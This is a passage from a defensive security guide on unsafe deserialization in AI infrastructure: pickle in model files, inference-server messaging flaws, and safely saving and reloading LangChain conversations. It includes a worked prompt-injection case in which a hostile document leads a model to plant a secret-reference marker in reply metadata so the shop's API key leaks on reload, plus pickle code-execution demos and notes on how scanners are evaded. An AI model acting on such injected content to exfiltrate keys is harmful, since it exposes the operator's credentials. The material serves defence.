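    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

data = pickle.dumps(Parcel())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The instructions in `data` use a stack, a pile of values from which later instructions take their inputs. In simplified form, they are:

| Instruction | Effect |
| - | - |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Import `print` and put it on the stack |
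| `SHORT_BINUNICODE` | Put the message on the stack |
| `TUPLE1` | Turn the message into a list of arguments |
| `REDUCE` | Call `print` with those arguments |
| `STOP` | Return whatever is on top of the stack |

The last line of the Python code therefore prints the message. It would do so even in a program without a `Parcel` class, because the instructions refer only to `print`. An attacker would instead name a function that runs operating-system commands.

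Checking a message after pickle has rebuilt it is too late to prevent code execution. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the inference server LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt it. By then, any function named in the message had already run.

### Scanners and restricted loaders for model files

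A model file mainly holds weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. PyTorch, the main library for building models, saves them with pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained a pickle file, and those that offered models only in pickle format together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

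They also tested four defences on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones:

| Defence | How it works | Malicious models stopped | Harmless models accepted |
| - | - | - | - |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a blocklist | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for four suspicious system calls | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | Allows a fixed list of functions | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
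| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

ModelScan and ModelTracer scan models for known signs of an attack. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions absent from its blocklist, and three fetched further harmful content while loading. ModelTracer did not flag models that only read or wrote files, although reading a file is enough to steal a password.

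Scanners also raise false alarms, which makes their warnings easier to dismiss. At the error rates in this test, if one of 1,000 models were malicious, ModelScan would flag about 63 harmless models and have an 11% chance of missing the malicious one.

Developers use models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) across more than 5,000 repositories. In the recurring code patterns they extracted, developers often bypassed the available safeguards and never verified where a model came from. These patterns would miss a developer who verified the source in an unusual way, and some of the flagged models are probably harmless. The figures show how far a bad model could spread, not how many projects an attacker has compromised.

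A restricted loader refuses any function that is not on its allowlist, so it does not have to recognise an attack. PyTorch's version, weights-only loading, permits the few functions that ordinary PyTorch weights need:

```python
weights = torch.load("model.bin", weights_only=True)
```

PyTorch has used `weights_only=True` by default since version 2.6, but a program can turn it off. The text-analysis library flair does so because its models need functions that the setting doesn't allow. In July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, disclosed that one of SGLang's loading routines could fall back to `weights_only=False` for `.bin` files from Hugging Face. As with LangGraph's strict mode, the PyTorch version number alone doesn't show whether the protection is on.

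### How PickleBall builds its allowlist

PickleBall creates an allowlist from the source code of the library that made the model. The user has to trust that library and know which class of model to expect. PickleBall then works as follows:

1. It starts with the model's class and looks for a `__reduce__` method.
2. If there is one, PickleBall allows the function that the method returns, and adds the types of that function's arguments to a queue.
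3. If there is none, it allows the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this for every class in the queue until none is left.

PickleBall produces two lists, one of names a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For the flair library, the first has 1,186 entries and the second 62. When a file imports something that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. A harmless model can therefore still load if the blocked import was only a leftover training setting.

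PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models correctly, compared with 62.3% for weights-only loading, and both rejected every malicious one. The whole improvement came from four of the 16 libraries tested (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11), where PickleBall accepted 46 of 95 harmless models and weights-only loading accepted none. In the other 12 libraries, weights-only loading accepted every harmless model and PickleBall failed on two.

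The test also understates how practical weights-only loading usually is. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that weights-only loading would reject, compared with 38% of the models in the test. Most teams can therefore leave this PyTorch default on and look for an alternative only when a model fails to load.

PickleBall adds a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading, but Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before it could analyse them. An attacker might also do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack on either restricted loader.

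A later case shows that a loader called "safe" may not be safe. SGLang's `SafeUnpickler` class relied on a blocklist, like the scanners. CERT/CC reported that an attacker could bypass it by sending a crafted adapter (a small set of extra weights) to a running server.

### What safetensors does not cover

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem for model weights. A safetensors file holds named arrays of numbers and their shapes, and has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, a format designed for fast loading, isn't known to have dangerous loading operations either. Most leading open models now come in one of these formats.

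A download can still contain pickle, because publishers often keep the old pickle file beside the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings. These files do no harm unopened, but a program may open one as a fallback. The shop should download only the files it needs and set its loader to accept only safetensors.

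The model's metadata can be dangerous too. A GGUF file can include a chat template, which arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. SGLang filled in these templates without a sandbox, so a crafted template could run code when somebody used the server's document-ranking feature, even if the file's weights were harmless. Secualive's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), an entry from a Japanese vulnerability database, lists this flaw as CVE-2026-5760.

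Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that configuration files can also trigger code while a model loads. Some models come with their own Python files, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. No weights format can make that safe. If the shop needs such a model, it should read the code first and pin the repository to the revision it has read.

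### ShadowMQ: pickle between processes

Processes within an inference server also send each other pickled data. A large model may need several GPUs or machines, so the server divides the work among processes that exchange requests and results. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python binding has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and passes it directly to `pickle.loads`. Anyone who can send a message to that function can run code on the server, without supplying a model file or influencing a model's output.

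The security company Oligo found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes the same flaw in six projects:

| Project | CVE number | Response by November 2025 |
| - | - | - |
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
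| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, June 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |

These fixes differ in strength. Replacing pickle removes the flaw. NVIDIA's authentication makes the server reject messages from anyone without a shared key, but an attacker who stole the key could get in again. vLLM's change protects only servers that use the new engine.

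Oligo attributes the spread of the flaws to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is good for these three projects. Oligo shows no similar evidence for Meta or NVIDIA, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. Its conclusion that the flaws all arose "because one project copied another's code" is therefore too broad.

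Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets (network connection points) open to the internet. It identified them by ZeroMQ's standard greeting, which doesn't show whether the program using the socket also uses pickle. Some sockets clearly belonged to inference servers, but it is unknown how many are vulnerable.

Severity scores were a poor guide to the original Llama flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives it two scores, 6.3 and 9.3. A team that acted only on critical scores could have ignored the flaw or treated it as an emergency, depending on which score its scanner displayed.

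### The same flaw in 2026

SGLang had more pickle flaws in 2026. In March, Orca Security found two in optional features that let outsiders run code without logging in. Version 0.5.10 fixed them, according to CERT/CC. CERT/CC described another in May, in the scheduler for image and video generation (*SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability*, 2026), and one in July, in the expert-parallel subsystem (*SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem*, 2026). SGLang's developers had begun moving to MessagePack by then, but pickle messaging was still on by default and the July flaw had no patch. CERT/CC recommended setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false in `environ.py` and keeping the server away from untrusted networks.

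CERT/CC writes that the scheduler listens on every network interface by default. Antiproof, the company that found the flaw, reports instead in *Three RCEs in SGLang* that the code accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but that every serving example in the official installation guide uses `--host 0.0.0.0`, which opens the socket to the network. Developers who copy these examples expose the socket whichever account of the default is correct.

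Closing internal ports doesn't stop attacks that arrive through the ordinary text-generation interface. Antiproof found that SGLang's interface could accept a custom function for adjusting the model's word choices, sent in a JSON field and encoded with dill, an extension of pickle. The server loaded the function without any check. This option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommended enabling it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

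Other projects had similar flaws:

| Project | CVE number | Affected versions |
| - | - | - |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Up to 1.1.0 |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-90919 | Up to 1.2.0 |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | Up to 0.5.3 |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-63767 | Up to 0.6.3 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | From 0.9.2, fixed in 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | From 0.3.9, fixed in 0.5.6 |

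NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail* describes LightLLM receiving pickle over WebSocket, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records the same mistake at another LightLLM address. Neither flaw involves ZeroMQ, so a search for ZeroMQ alone would miss both. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* and Lutra Security's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) appear to concern the same KTransformers scheduler socket, so the second record may only show that the flaw persisted after version 0.5.3.

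LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM by storing and sharing earlier work, used MessagePack, but one extension type passed its contents to pickle, so the safer format gave no protection. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported on 7 October that no fix existed and that the project's Kubernetes example opened LMCache's socket to the network. By 16 October, version 0.5.6 had replaced pickle with an allowlist of message types, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). It also closed the socket in the examples and stopped running the official containers with full administrator rights.

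### Finding copied code

A package inventory would not have warned SGLang users when vLLM's flaw became public in May 2025. The advisory was for `vllm`, but their inventories would have listed only `sglang`, because SGLang had copied a file from vLLM, which doesn't create a dependency. Searching the inventory for pickle wouldn't have helped either, since pickle comes with Python and isn't listed as a separate package.

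The simplest alternative is to search the text of the installed packages:

```
grep -rnE "recv_pyobj|(pickle|dill)\.loads?\(|weights_only=False" .venv/lib
grep -rniE "(adapted|copied) from" .venv/lib
```

The first command lists places that may load pickle, and the second finds comments like the one in SGLang. Many results will be harmless, such as a package reading its own temporary files, so somebody has to check whether outside data can reach each one. The first command misses code that loads pickle under another name, and the second misses copied files if developers deleted the comment.

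Clone detectors can recognise code after someone has renamed its variables or rearranged it. *VulCoCo* (2025) first searches for functions that resemble a known vulnerable one, then uses a language model to check whether each match still contains the flaw. The second step is necessary because a repaired copy may differ from the vulnerable original by only a line.

Some projects repeat a flaw without copying any code. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, give an example from two model-training tools. In LLaMA-Factory, a user could enter an adapter's location on a web page, and the program opened the adapter with `torch.load` without a safe setting. ms-swift had the same weakness, but its web page put the location into a command that started a separate program to load the file. A tool that compares code or follows function calls could easily miss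 that the two flaws are the same.

InfraScope uses language-model agents to describe how a known flaw works and then look for the same behaviour in other projects. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 suspected flaws, of which 24 were real. The coding agent Claude Code found slightly more real flaws from the same starting information, but used over seven times as much text. A company without a specialised tool could therefore give a coding agent the advisory for a known flaw and the source code of its own inference server, then have a person verify the results.

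The shop can also check which ports its server has open without knowing the code. On Linux, `ss -ltnp` lists each listening port and the program using it. A port listed as `127.0.0.1:5555` accepts connections only from the same machine, while one listed as `0.0.0.0:5555` accepts them from any network that can reach the machine. If the shop runs SGLang on one machine, only the port that serves the assistant's requests needs to be reachable from outside it. Any other open port is worth closing, even if it appears in no advisory.

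## Storing and reloading model output safely

Whoever runs the model, the shop's assistant still has to save conversations and reload them when customers return. Six rules make this safer, starting with the strongest:

1. Copy the model's output into plain fields under a fixed schema.
2. Store data, not objects.
3. Keep type markers where the data cannot imitate them.
4. Allow only the classes that a particular load needs.
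5. Never look up secrets while loading.
6. Reload in a process with few privileges.

The rules at the top keep hostile data from becoming an object, and those at the bottom limit the damage if it does. Any of these rules can fail, so the shop needs several. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list weak schemas and corrupted stored state among the weaknesses of AI agents, and argue that isolated defences rarely make a system secure.

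### Plain fields under a fixed schema

A schema for the assistant's answers could have two fields, the speaker's role and the text. A prompt injection may put an `lc` dictionary in the reply's metadata, but the program never copies the metadata, so no later code can mistake the dictionary for an object. The assistant already takes only the text of each customer's question, which protects the shop from LangChain's May 2026 flaw in the same way.

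Someone has to decide which fields the application needs and revise the schema whenever the team wants to use a new feature of the model. The rule fails if a developer avoids that work by adding a catch-all field that accepts any dictionary.

Copying the wanted parts is also safer than removing the dangerous ones. Pydantic AI, another agent framework, can accept a conversation history from a user's browser and strips out any unanswered tool calls from it. Rapid7, a security company, describes a flaw in this step that was fixed in versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0. The code chose which message to inspect before it cleaned the history. If cleaning emptied the last message, the code dropped it, and the previous message became the last one without being inspected. A tool call in that message then ran with the attacker's arguments, unless the tool required a person's approval.

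Ideally, the shop copies data into a fixed schema before the framework handles it. The shop can do this for customers' questions, but LangChain calls the model, so replies reach LangChain's code first. With `astream_events(version="v1")`, the vulnerable save and reload took place inside that code. To check replies earlier, the shop would have to call the model through the provider's own library and give up much of the framework's convenience. The shop therefore still needs framework updates even if it uses a fixed schema.

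### Data instead of objects

A file of numbers, strings and lists can't run anything when a program loads it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Python guide demonstrates this by replacing pickle with JSON in a small messaging program. The new version reads two named fields, converts one to a whole number and the other to text, and puts them in a `Message` object that the program itself creates. It stops with an error when it receives the guide's pickle attack, because the input isn't JSON.

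Moving away from pickle is harder when existing data is stored in it. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) switched its stored sessions from pickle to JSON in version 1.22.0. ADK's *Session database schema migration* describes a script that converts the old database into a new one. The script presumably has to unpickle the old sessions to read them, so a cautious team would run it on a machine without production secrets. ADK still reads old databases, and a team that never migrates keeps using pickle.

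Plain data can still cause harm if the program acts on it. In the Python edition of the Strands Agents framework, an agent whose history ends with a tool call runs that tool immediately, without asking the model. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that whoever wrote the tool call therefore chooses both the tool and its arguments. Deleting tool calls from the end of the history prevents this, but forged tool results elsewhere can still mislead the model. A history containing hostile web addresses could also make applications built on Pydantic AI contact internal machines, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026).

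### Type markers outside the data

LangChain needs escaping because its `lc` marker sits inside the same dictionaries that hold users' data. Storing the record's type in a separate database column avoids the need for escaping. If the shop's code writes `assistant_answer` in the `kind` column, nothing in the `data` column can change it.

Escaping is easy to get wrong. LangChain left it out until December 2025 and did not cover one case until May 2026. Microsoft's Agent Framework reserves the keys `__pickled__` and `__type__` for its own markers. In June 2026 the contributor moonbox3 proposed a change in *Python* (2026) so that a user's dictionary containing either key would reload as ordinary data.

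A separate `kind` column works better for whole records than for nested objects. It doesn't protect against someone who can write to the database, because they can change that column too.

### Only the classes a load needs

Sometimes the shop may have to use LangChain's own loader. It can then name the classes it expects:

```python
history = load(data, allowed_objects=[HumanMessage, AIMessage])
```

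LangChain recommends a broader setting, `allowed_objects='messages'`, which allows chat messages in general, including `SystemMessage`. The explicit list above excludes `SystemMessage`, so a customer can't plant a message that the model would read as coming from the shop. An empty list blocks every object.

Developers have to keep the list of permitted classes up to date, since omitting one can stop an old conversation from loading. The list also doesn't restrict what the permitted classes do. Their constructors still run, with values from the stored data.

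The setting may also have no effect. UiPath's forum post reports that LangGraph's development server ignored the allowlist in its configuration file and started normally even when the value was obviously invalid. In *How to register type in langgraph*, another user, sog, had apparently set an environment variable that does not exist. The reply explains that LangGraph reads the real one, `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`, once, when a program imports LangGraph, so setting it later does nothing. MongoDB's *Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* records that its checkpointer at first gave developers no way to pass an allowlist. MongoDB has since fixed this.

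### No secrets while loading

A loader that never looks up secrets can't put one into an object an attacker has described. LangChain's `secrets_from_env` setting is now off by default. For programs that need a key, GitHub recommends passing a map of only the required secrets instead of giving the loader access to the whole environment.

The map is safer, but an attacker may have changed the server address in a saved chat model. If the program supplies the real OpenAI key while loading that model, the model will send the key to the attacker with its first request. It is better to create the model in code, with a fixed address and key, and load only the conversation. Changing the model then requires a new release of the assistant or a separate settings file. This approach does not protect the key if hostile code runs in a process that already holds it in a variable, because that code can read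 the process's memory.

### A process with few privileges

The last rule limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. If the process that loads conversations doesn't have the password to the order database and can contact only the addresses it needs, an attacker who takes it over gains much less.

In the strictest design, a small separate program with no internet access or model key reads the stored conversation and returns plain fields to the assistant. This adds a service to maintain, slightly delays every reload, and is awkward with LangGraph, whose checkpointer runs inside the assistant. The shop would find it easier to move `look_up_order` into a separate service that holds the order database password and checks the customer's login. With either design, an attacker who takes over the loading process can still read the conversations it can access, so this rule is the weakest.

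### One conversation, saved and reloaded

Suppose the shop keeps finished conversations in its own database table. The assistant tells a customer that order 4417 has shipped, but a hostile document has also made the model put this in the reply's metadata:

```json
{"note": {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}}
```

An unsafe version of the shop's code saves the entire reply:

```python
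# Save
db.save(chat_id, dumps(reply))

# Reload
reply = loads(db.fetch(chat_id), secrets_from_env=True)
```

With `langchain-core` 1.2.4, `dumps` stores the marker unchanged and `loads` replaces it with the shop's OpenAI key. This puts the key in the conversation's metadata, where a log or a later answer could reveal it. Version 1.2.5 escapes the marker, but anyone who can write to the table can still insert an unescaped one.

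The safe version saves two fields:

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict
from langchain_core.messages import AIMessage, HumanMessage

class Turn(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
    role: Literal["customer", "assistant"]
    text: str

# Save: copy the text and leave the metadata behind
turn = Turn(role="assistant", text=str(reply.text))
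db.save(chat_id, turn.model_dump_json())

# Reload: check the fields, then let the code choose the class
def load_turn(data):
    turn = Turn.model_validate_json(data)
    if turn.role == "customer":
        return HumanMessage(content=turn.text)
    return AIMessage(content=turn.text)
```

The marker never reaches the table. If the model writes the same marker in its visible answer, JSON stores it as a string, and it is still a string when reloaded. Someone who edits the table can change what the assistant appears to have said, but can't add another field or choose another class.

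The stored conversation no longer contains the order record that `look_up_order` returned. This is an advantage for this shop, because the order's status may have changed by the time the customer returns, and the assistant will have to look it up again.

If the shop prefers to keep everything in LangGraph's checkpointer, it can do the same copying in the step that calls the model. That step should return a new message with only the text and any checked tool calls, so that the metadata never enters the saved state. The shop should also turn on strict mode.

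| Flaw | Rule that stops it | Next defence |
| - | - | - |
| A marker in a reply's metadata becomes an object (CVE-2025-68664) | Plain fields | Type markers outside the data |
| A customer's JSON becomes a system message (CVE-2026-44843) | Plain fields | A class list without `SystemMessage` |
| A forged checkpoint calls any function (CVE-2026-28277) | Data instead of objects | LangGraph's strict mode |
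| A saved model contacts an attacker's server | Data instead of objects | A class list with only messages |
| Stored text names an environment variable | No secrets while loading | A process that holds few secrets |
| A history from outside contains a tool call | A schema with no field for tool calls | Approval by a person |
| The loader has an unknown flaw | Data instead of objects | A process with few privileges |

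### What signing can and cannot detect

The shop can also sign each stored conversation. A program that reads its own data usually does this with an HMAC, a short code calculated from the data and a secret key. If someone changes the data without having the key, the code no longer matches.

```python
def sign(chat_id, data):
    return hmac.new(KEY, f"{chat_id}:{data}".encode(),
                    hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()

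# Before parsing anything
if not hmac.compare_digest(sign(chat_id, row.data), row.tag):
    raise ValueError("This conversation has changed in storage")
```

The signature check has to come before loading. In OpenSSF's pickle example, the check rejects the forged data before any of the attacker's commands can run. Including the conversation's number in the signed data also prevents anyone from copying one customer's signed row into another customer's conversation.

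Signing would stop the forged LangGraph checkpoints, including those that arrived through a manipulated search, because the attacker does not have the key. It also detects changes that still fit the schema. If a saved refund is changed from £20 to £2,000, the new amount is still a valid number, but it no longer matches the signature.

A signature shows which program saved the data but not who influenced its contents, so signing doesn't help when the application itself saves something hostile. In the worked example, the assistant receives the marker from the model, serialises it and signs it with the correct key. The signature matches on reloading because nobody has changed the data since. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the December advisory, describes the same problem with unsigned data, where an application that trusts its own serialised output is vulnerable if users or the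 model can influence what goes into it.

The signature above also fails to detect when an attacker replaces a newer row with an older one, because the older row's signature is still valid. To catch that, the shop would have to keep the latest version number somewhere the attacker can't write. The key must stay out of the database. After each key change, the program needs the previous key for a while, or old conversations will fail to load.

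Encryption can replace a signature only if it also detects changes. LangChain's *encrypted* documents a serialiser that encrypts checkpoints with a cipher the developer chooses, so whether it detects changes depends on that choice. A team that adds encryption or signatures to an existing system should test that the program rejects any row with neither. If the program still accepts old, unprotected rows, an attacker can write a new row in the same unprotected format.

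Signing is most useful for stored state that triggers an action, such as a refund waiting for approval. For a plain-text history, restricting write access to the table may be enough.

### Round-trip tests

A developer can test the escaping by saving data that imitates a marker and checking that it comes back unchanged:

```python
FAKE = {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["CANARY"]}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("value", [
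    {"note": FAKE},
    {"note": [FAKE]},
    {"note": {"__lc_escaped__": FAKE}},
])
def test_markers_stay_data(value, monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setenv("CANARY", "must-not-appear")
    assert loads(dumps(value), secrets_from_env=True) == value
```

The test turns on the dangerous setting because, with it off, the fake secret would stay hidden even if the escaping were broken. Additional test cases should put the marker in the metadata of messages and documents, because a framework may handle those with different code.

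LangChain's own tests use the same idea. Supermodel Tools' *test_secret_injection.py* reproduces part of them, including a helper that places a recognisable value in the environment, saves and reloads hostile data, and checks that the value does not appear in the result. But the helper passes JSON text to `load()`, the same mistake as in GitHub's sample code, so the check would pass even on a vulnerable version. Other tests in the same file may cover the gap. Developers can catch this kind of mistake by first checking that a new test fails on a vulnerable version, such as `langchain-core` 1.2.4.

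The allowlist also needs a test, because many of its settings can have no effect without any warning. To test it, the developer saves an object of a made-up class through the real checkpointer and reloads it. In strict mode, LangGraph should return a plain dictionary. If it returns the original object, the restriction is not working.

### Network calls and build rules

Loading a conversation should not contact any other machine, apart from the database that holds it. This test reads hostile samples that are already in memory and records any attempt to connect:

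```python
def test_loading_makes_no_calls(monkeypatch):
    calls = []
    def refuse(*args, **kwargs):
        calls.append(args)
        raise OSError("No network in this test")
    monkeypatch.setattr("socket.socket.connect", refuse)
    monkeypatch.setattr("socket.getaddrinfo", refuse)
    for sample in HOSTILE_SAMPLES:
        try:
            load_turn(sample)
        except ValueError:
            pass  # refusing the sample is fine
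    assert calls == []
```

The list matters because the code under test may catch the error and continue, hiding the attempt. One sample should describe `ChatBedrockConverse`, the class that contacts a server as soon as a program creates an instance. The test misses connections made by a separate process or by compiled code that bypasses Python, so it is worth repeating in a container without network access. The test should also continue into the next turn, with a fake model, because a hostile web address may have no effect until the framework prepares its next request.

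Build rules can catch risky settings before anyone runs the code. This one searches the shop's own code and fails the build if it finds a match:

```
! grep -rnE 'pickle_fallback=True|secrets_from_env=True|allowed_objects="(all|core)"|init_validator=None|version="v1"' app/
```

According to Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, versions of LangGraph's checkpoint package before 4.0.0 set `pickle_fallback=True` by default for the cache, so values that MessagePack couldn't store could be saved with pickle. This affected only applications that had switched caching on.

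A text search can't find a dangerous default, because the setting does not appear in the developer's code. The shop can instead let only one file call `load`, `loads` or `pickle`, and fail the build if any other file does. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, flags pickle with rule B301. OpenSSF notes that Bandit also flags code that properly checks a signature first, so somebody has to review each alert and record any exception. The tests also need an exception, because they use the dangerous settings on purpose.

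### Streaming, tracing and paused agents

Strict schemas cause few problems for streaming, one of the features developers may object that they break. The assistant can display each piece of text as it arrives and validate the complete answer before saving it. Each piece still needs the usual checks for text shown on a web page, and a tool call has to wait until all its arguments have arrived.

Tracing needs the metadata that the schema leaves out, because engineers use it to find faults. The shop can send it to the tracing service as text, provided no program later rebuilds objects from the trace. Anyone turning old traces into test conversations should pass them through the same schema as any other input.

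The objection is stronger for agents that pause and resume. A user reports in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, that an agent crashed when it reloaded a conversation because the provider rejected a tool call without its `thought_signature`. The user blamed ADK for removing this metadata before saving. The agent ran ADK 1.21.0, which predates the move to JSON, so the new storage format did not cause the crash. But a schema that left out the field would cause the same error. The remedy is to add `thought_signature` to the schema as a named text field with a maximum length. Keeping all the metadata would also fix the crash, but would let the hostile marker back in.

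A fixed schema can hold a great deal, including unfinished tool calls. Pydantic recommends saving message histories as JSON through a single adapter that covers every permitted message type. According to Pydantic's *Messages and chat history*, a resumed run can pick up tool calls that were waiting for a result. Pydantic AI records a pause in reserved metadata, and its cleaning function deletes that metadata from messages sent by a browser so that a user can't fake a pause.

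OpenAI's agent toolkit also saves a paused run as JSON, and this works with streaming. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the program that reloads the run supplies the agent itself:

```python
state = await RunState.from_json(agent, stored)
```

The tools and instructions therefore come from the shop's current code, while the file records where the run stopped. The developer can also keep sensitive context out of the file and supply it when reloading. OpenAI suggests storing a version marker with runs that may wait a long time, because the tools may change before they resume. The shop's saved conversations have the same problem, because the `Turn` schema refuses unknown fields. When the shop adds a field, it should update every program that reads conversations before it starts saving that field.

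Suppose the assistant can prepare refunds, which an employee has to approve. The shop has a `Refund` class with useful functions, and it wants the object back when the run resumes. Usually it can save the order number and the amount, then create a new `Refund` from them in code. If the object has to pass through LangGraph, the developer can permit that one class:

```python
serde = JsonPlusSerializer(allowed_msgpack_modules=[Refund])
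checkpointer = PostgresSaver(connection, serde=serde)
```

This also turns on strict mode for everything else, so the developer should test old conversations before releasing it.

Some frameworks use pickle for such objects. Microsoft's Agent Framework does so in its file and Azure Cosmos DB storage, with an allowlist that developers can extend. An unlisted type causes an error, which is easier to notice than LangGraph's dictionary. Microsoft calls checkpoint storage a trust boundary and tells developers never to load checkpoints that somebody may have altered. Avoiding pickle means keeping checkpoints in memory, where a restart erases them, or writing custom storage. Teams that use pickle should sign their checkpoints and reload them in a process that has access to few secrets.

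Whatever the format, the program should check the refund again before paying it. The order must still belong to the customer, and the amount must not exceed what they paid. The approval should cover that exact order and amount, so that nobody can change either after the employee has agreed.

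## Answering a security advisory

However safely the shop stores its data, new advisories will keep arriving for the frameworks it runs. Answering one takes seven steps:

1. Identify every installation of an affected version.
2. Judge which of them an attacker could reach.
3. Contain the exposed ones.
4. Install the fix.
5. Look back over the vulnerable period for signs of an attack.
6. Replace credentials that may have leaked.
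7. Record whatever stays unfixed, with an owner and an end date.

The shop can close the advisory when every affected installation either runs a fixed version or has a dated exception. The steps can overlap, because a server that strangers can reach may need containing before anybody has finished listing the affected installations.

### Eight services and two advisories

Suppose the shop now runs eight services built on LangChain. On 1 December 2026 its developer checks the inventory against two advisories for `langchain-core`. LangChain fixed the December 2025 flaw in 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and the May 2026 flaw in 0.3.85 and 1.3.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026).

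| Service | `langchain-core` | December flaw | May flaw |
| - | - | - | - |
| Support assistant | 1.2.5 | Fixed | Affected |
| Returns portal | 0.3.81 | Fixed | Affected |
| Product adviser | 1.1.0 | Affected | Affected |
| Complaints job | 0.3.80 | Affected | Affected |
| Invoice reader | 0.3.9 | Affected | Affected |
| Marketing notebook | 0.1.53 | Affected | Affected |
| Staff help desk | 0.3.86 | Fixed | Fixed |
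| Assistant's test copy | 1.3.3 | Fixed | Fixed |

The support assistant and the returns portal were last updated to fix the December flaw, and both are still affected by the May flaw. Anyone who follows older guidance today can make the same mistake. Microsoft's post on LangGrinch recommends 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 "or later", but those two versions have the May flaw.

The notebook's version, 0.1.53, is old but not unusual. It accounted for 10.7 million downloads in the latest quarter, or 2.3% of the total, according to pepy.tech's *langchain-core*. Automated builds inflate that number, so it does not measure installations.

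A short script avoids mistakes in comparing versions:

```python
from packaging.version import Version as V

FIXED = {"December": ("0.3.81", "1.2.5"), "May": ("0.3.85", "1.3.3")}

def affected(version, flaw):
    old_line, new_line = FIXED[flaw]
    v = V(version)
    return v < V(old_line) or V("1.0.0") <= v < V(new_line)
```

### When records of the same flaw disagree

The script depends on accurate version ranges, and databases sometimes give different ranges for the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) states the correct fixed versions in its description, but its list of affected versions includes `langchain-core` 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7, along with releases of more than 30 other packages, from `langchain-anthropic` to `langchain-xai`. The record describes the flaw by ranges in LangChain's Git repository, where many packages share one history, and the list appears to contain the release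 labels of all of them. The list also omits some versions within the stated ranges, including 0.1.53 and 1.0.0.

PYSEC-2026-373, the Python community's record that OSV also publishes, makes the opposite error. Its only range ends at 0.3.81, so it omits versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. This was probably an oversight, because the community's record of the May flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), has both ranges. However, that record appeared on 13 July, more than nine weeks after GitHub's advisory.

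Microsoft also published a query that searches its Defender inventory for affected devices. The version limits are right for `langchain-core`, but the query applies them to any software with "langchain" in its name:

```
| where SoftwareName has "langchain"
```

Other LangChain packages have their own version numbers. The support assistant has `langchain` 1.2.0 and `langchain-core` 1.2.5, and the query would flag `langchain` because 1.2.0 is below 1.2.5. It would also flag `langchain-text-splitters` 1.1.0 on a machine with a fixed core package.

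For the December flaw, three of the shop's services would get these results:

| Source | Assistant (1.2.5) | Product adviser (1.1.0) | Notebook (0.1.53) |
| - | - | - | - |
| Maintainers' advisory | Fixed | Affected | Affected |
| OSV's list for the CVE number | Affected (wrong) | Affected | Not listed (wrong) |
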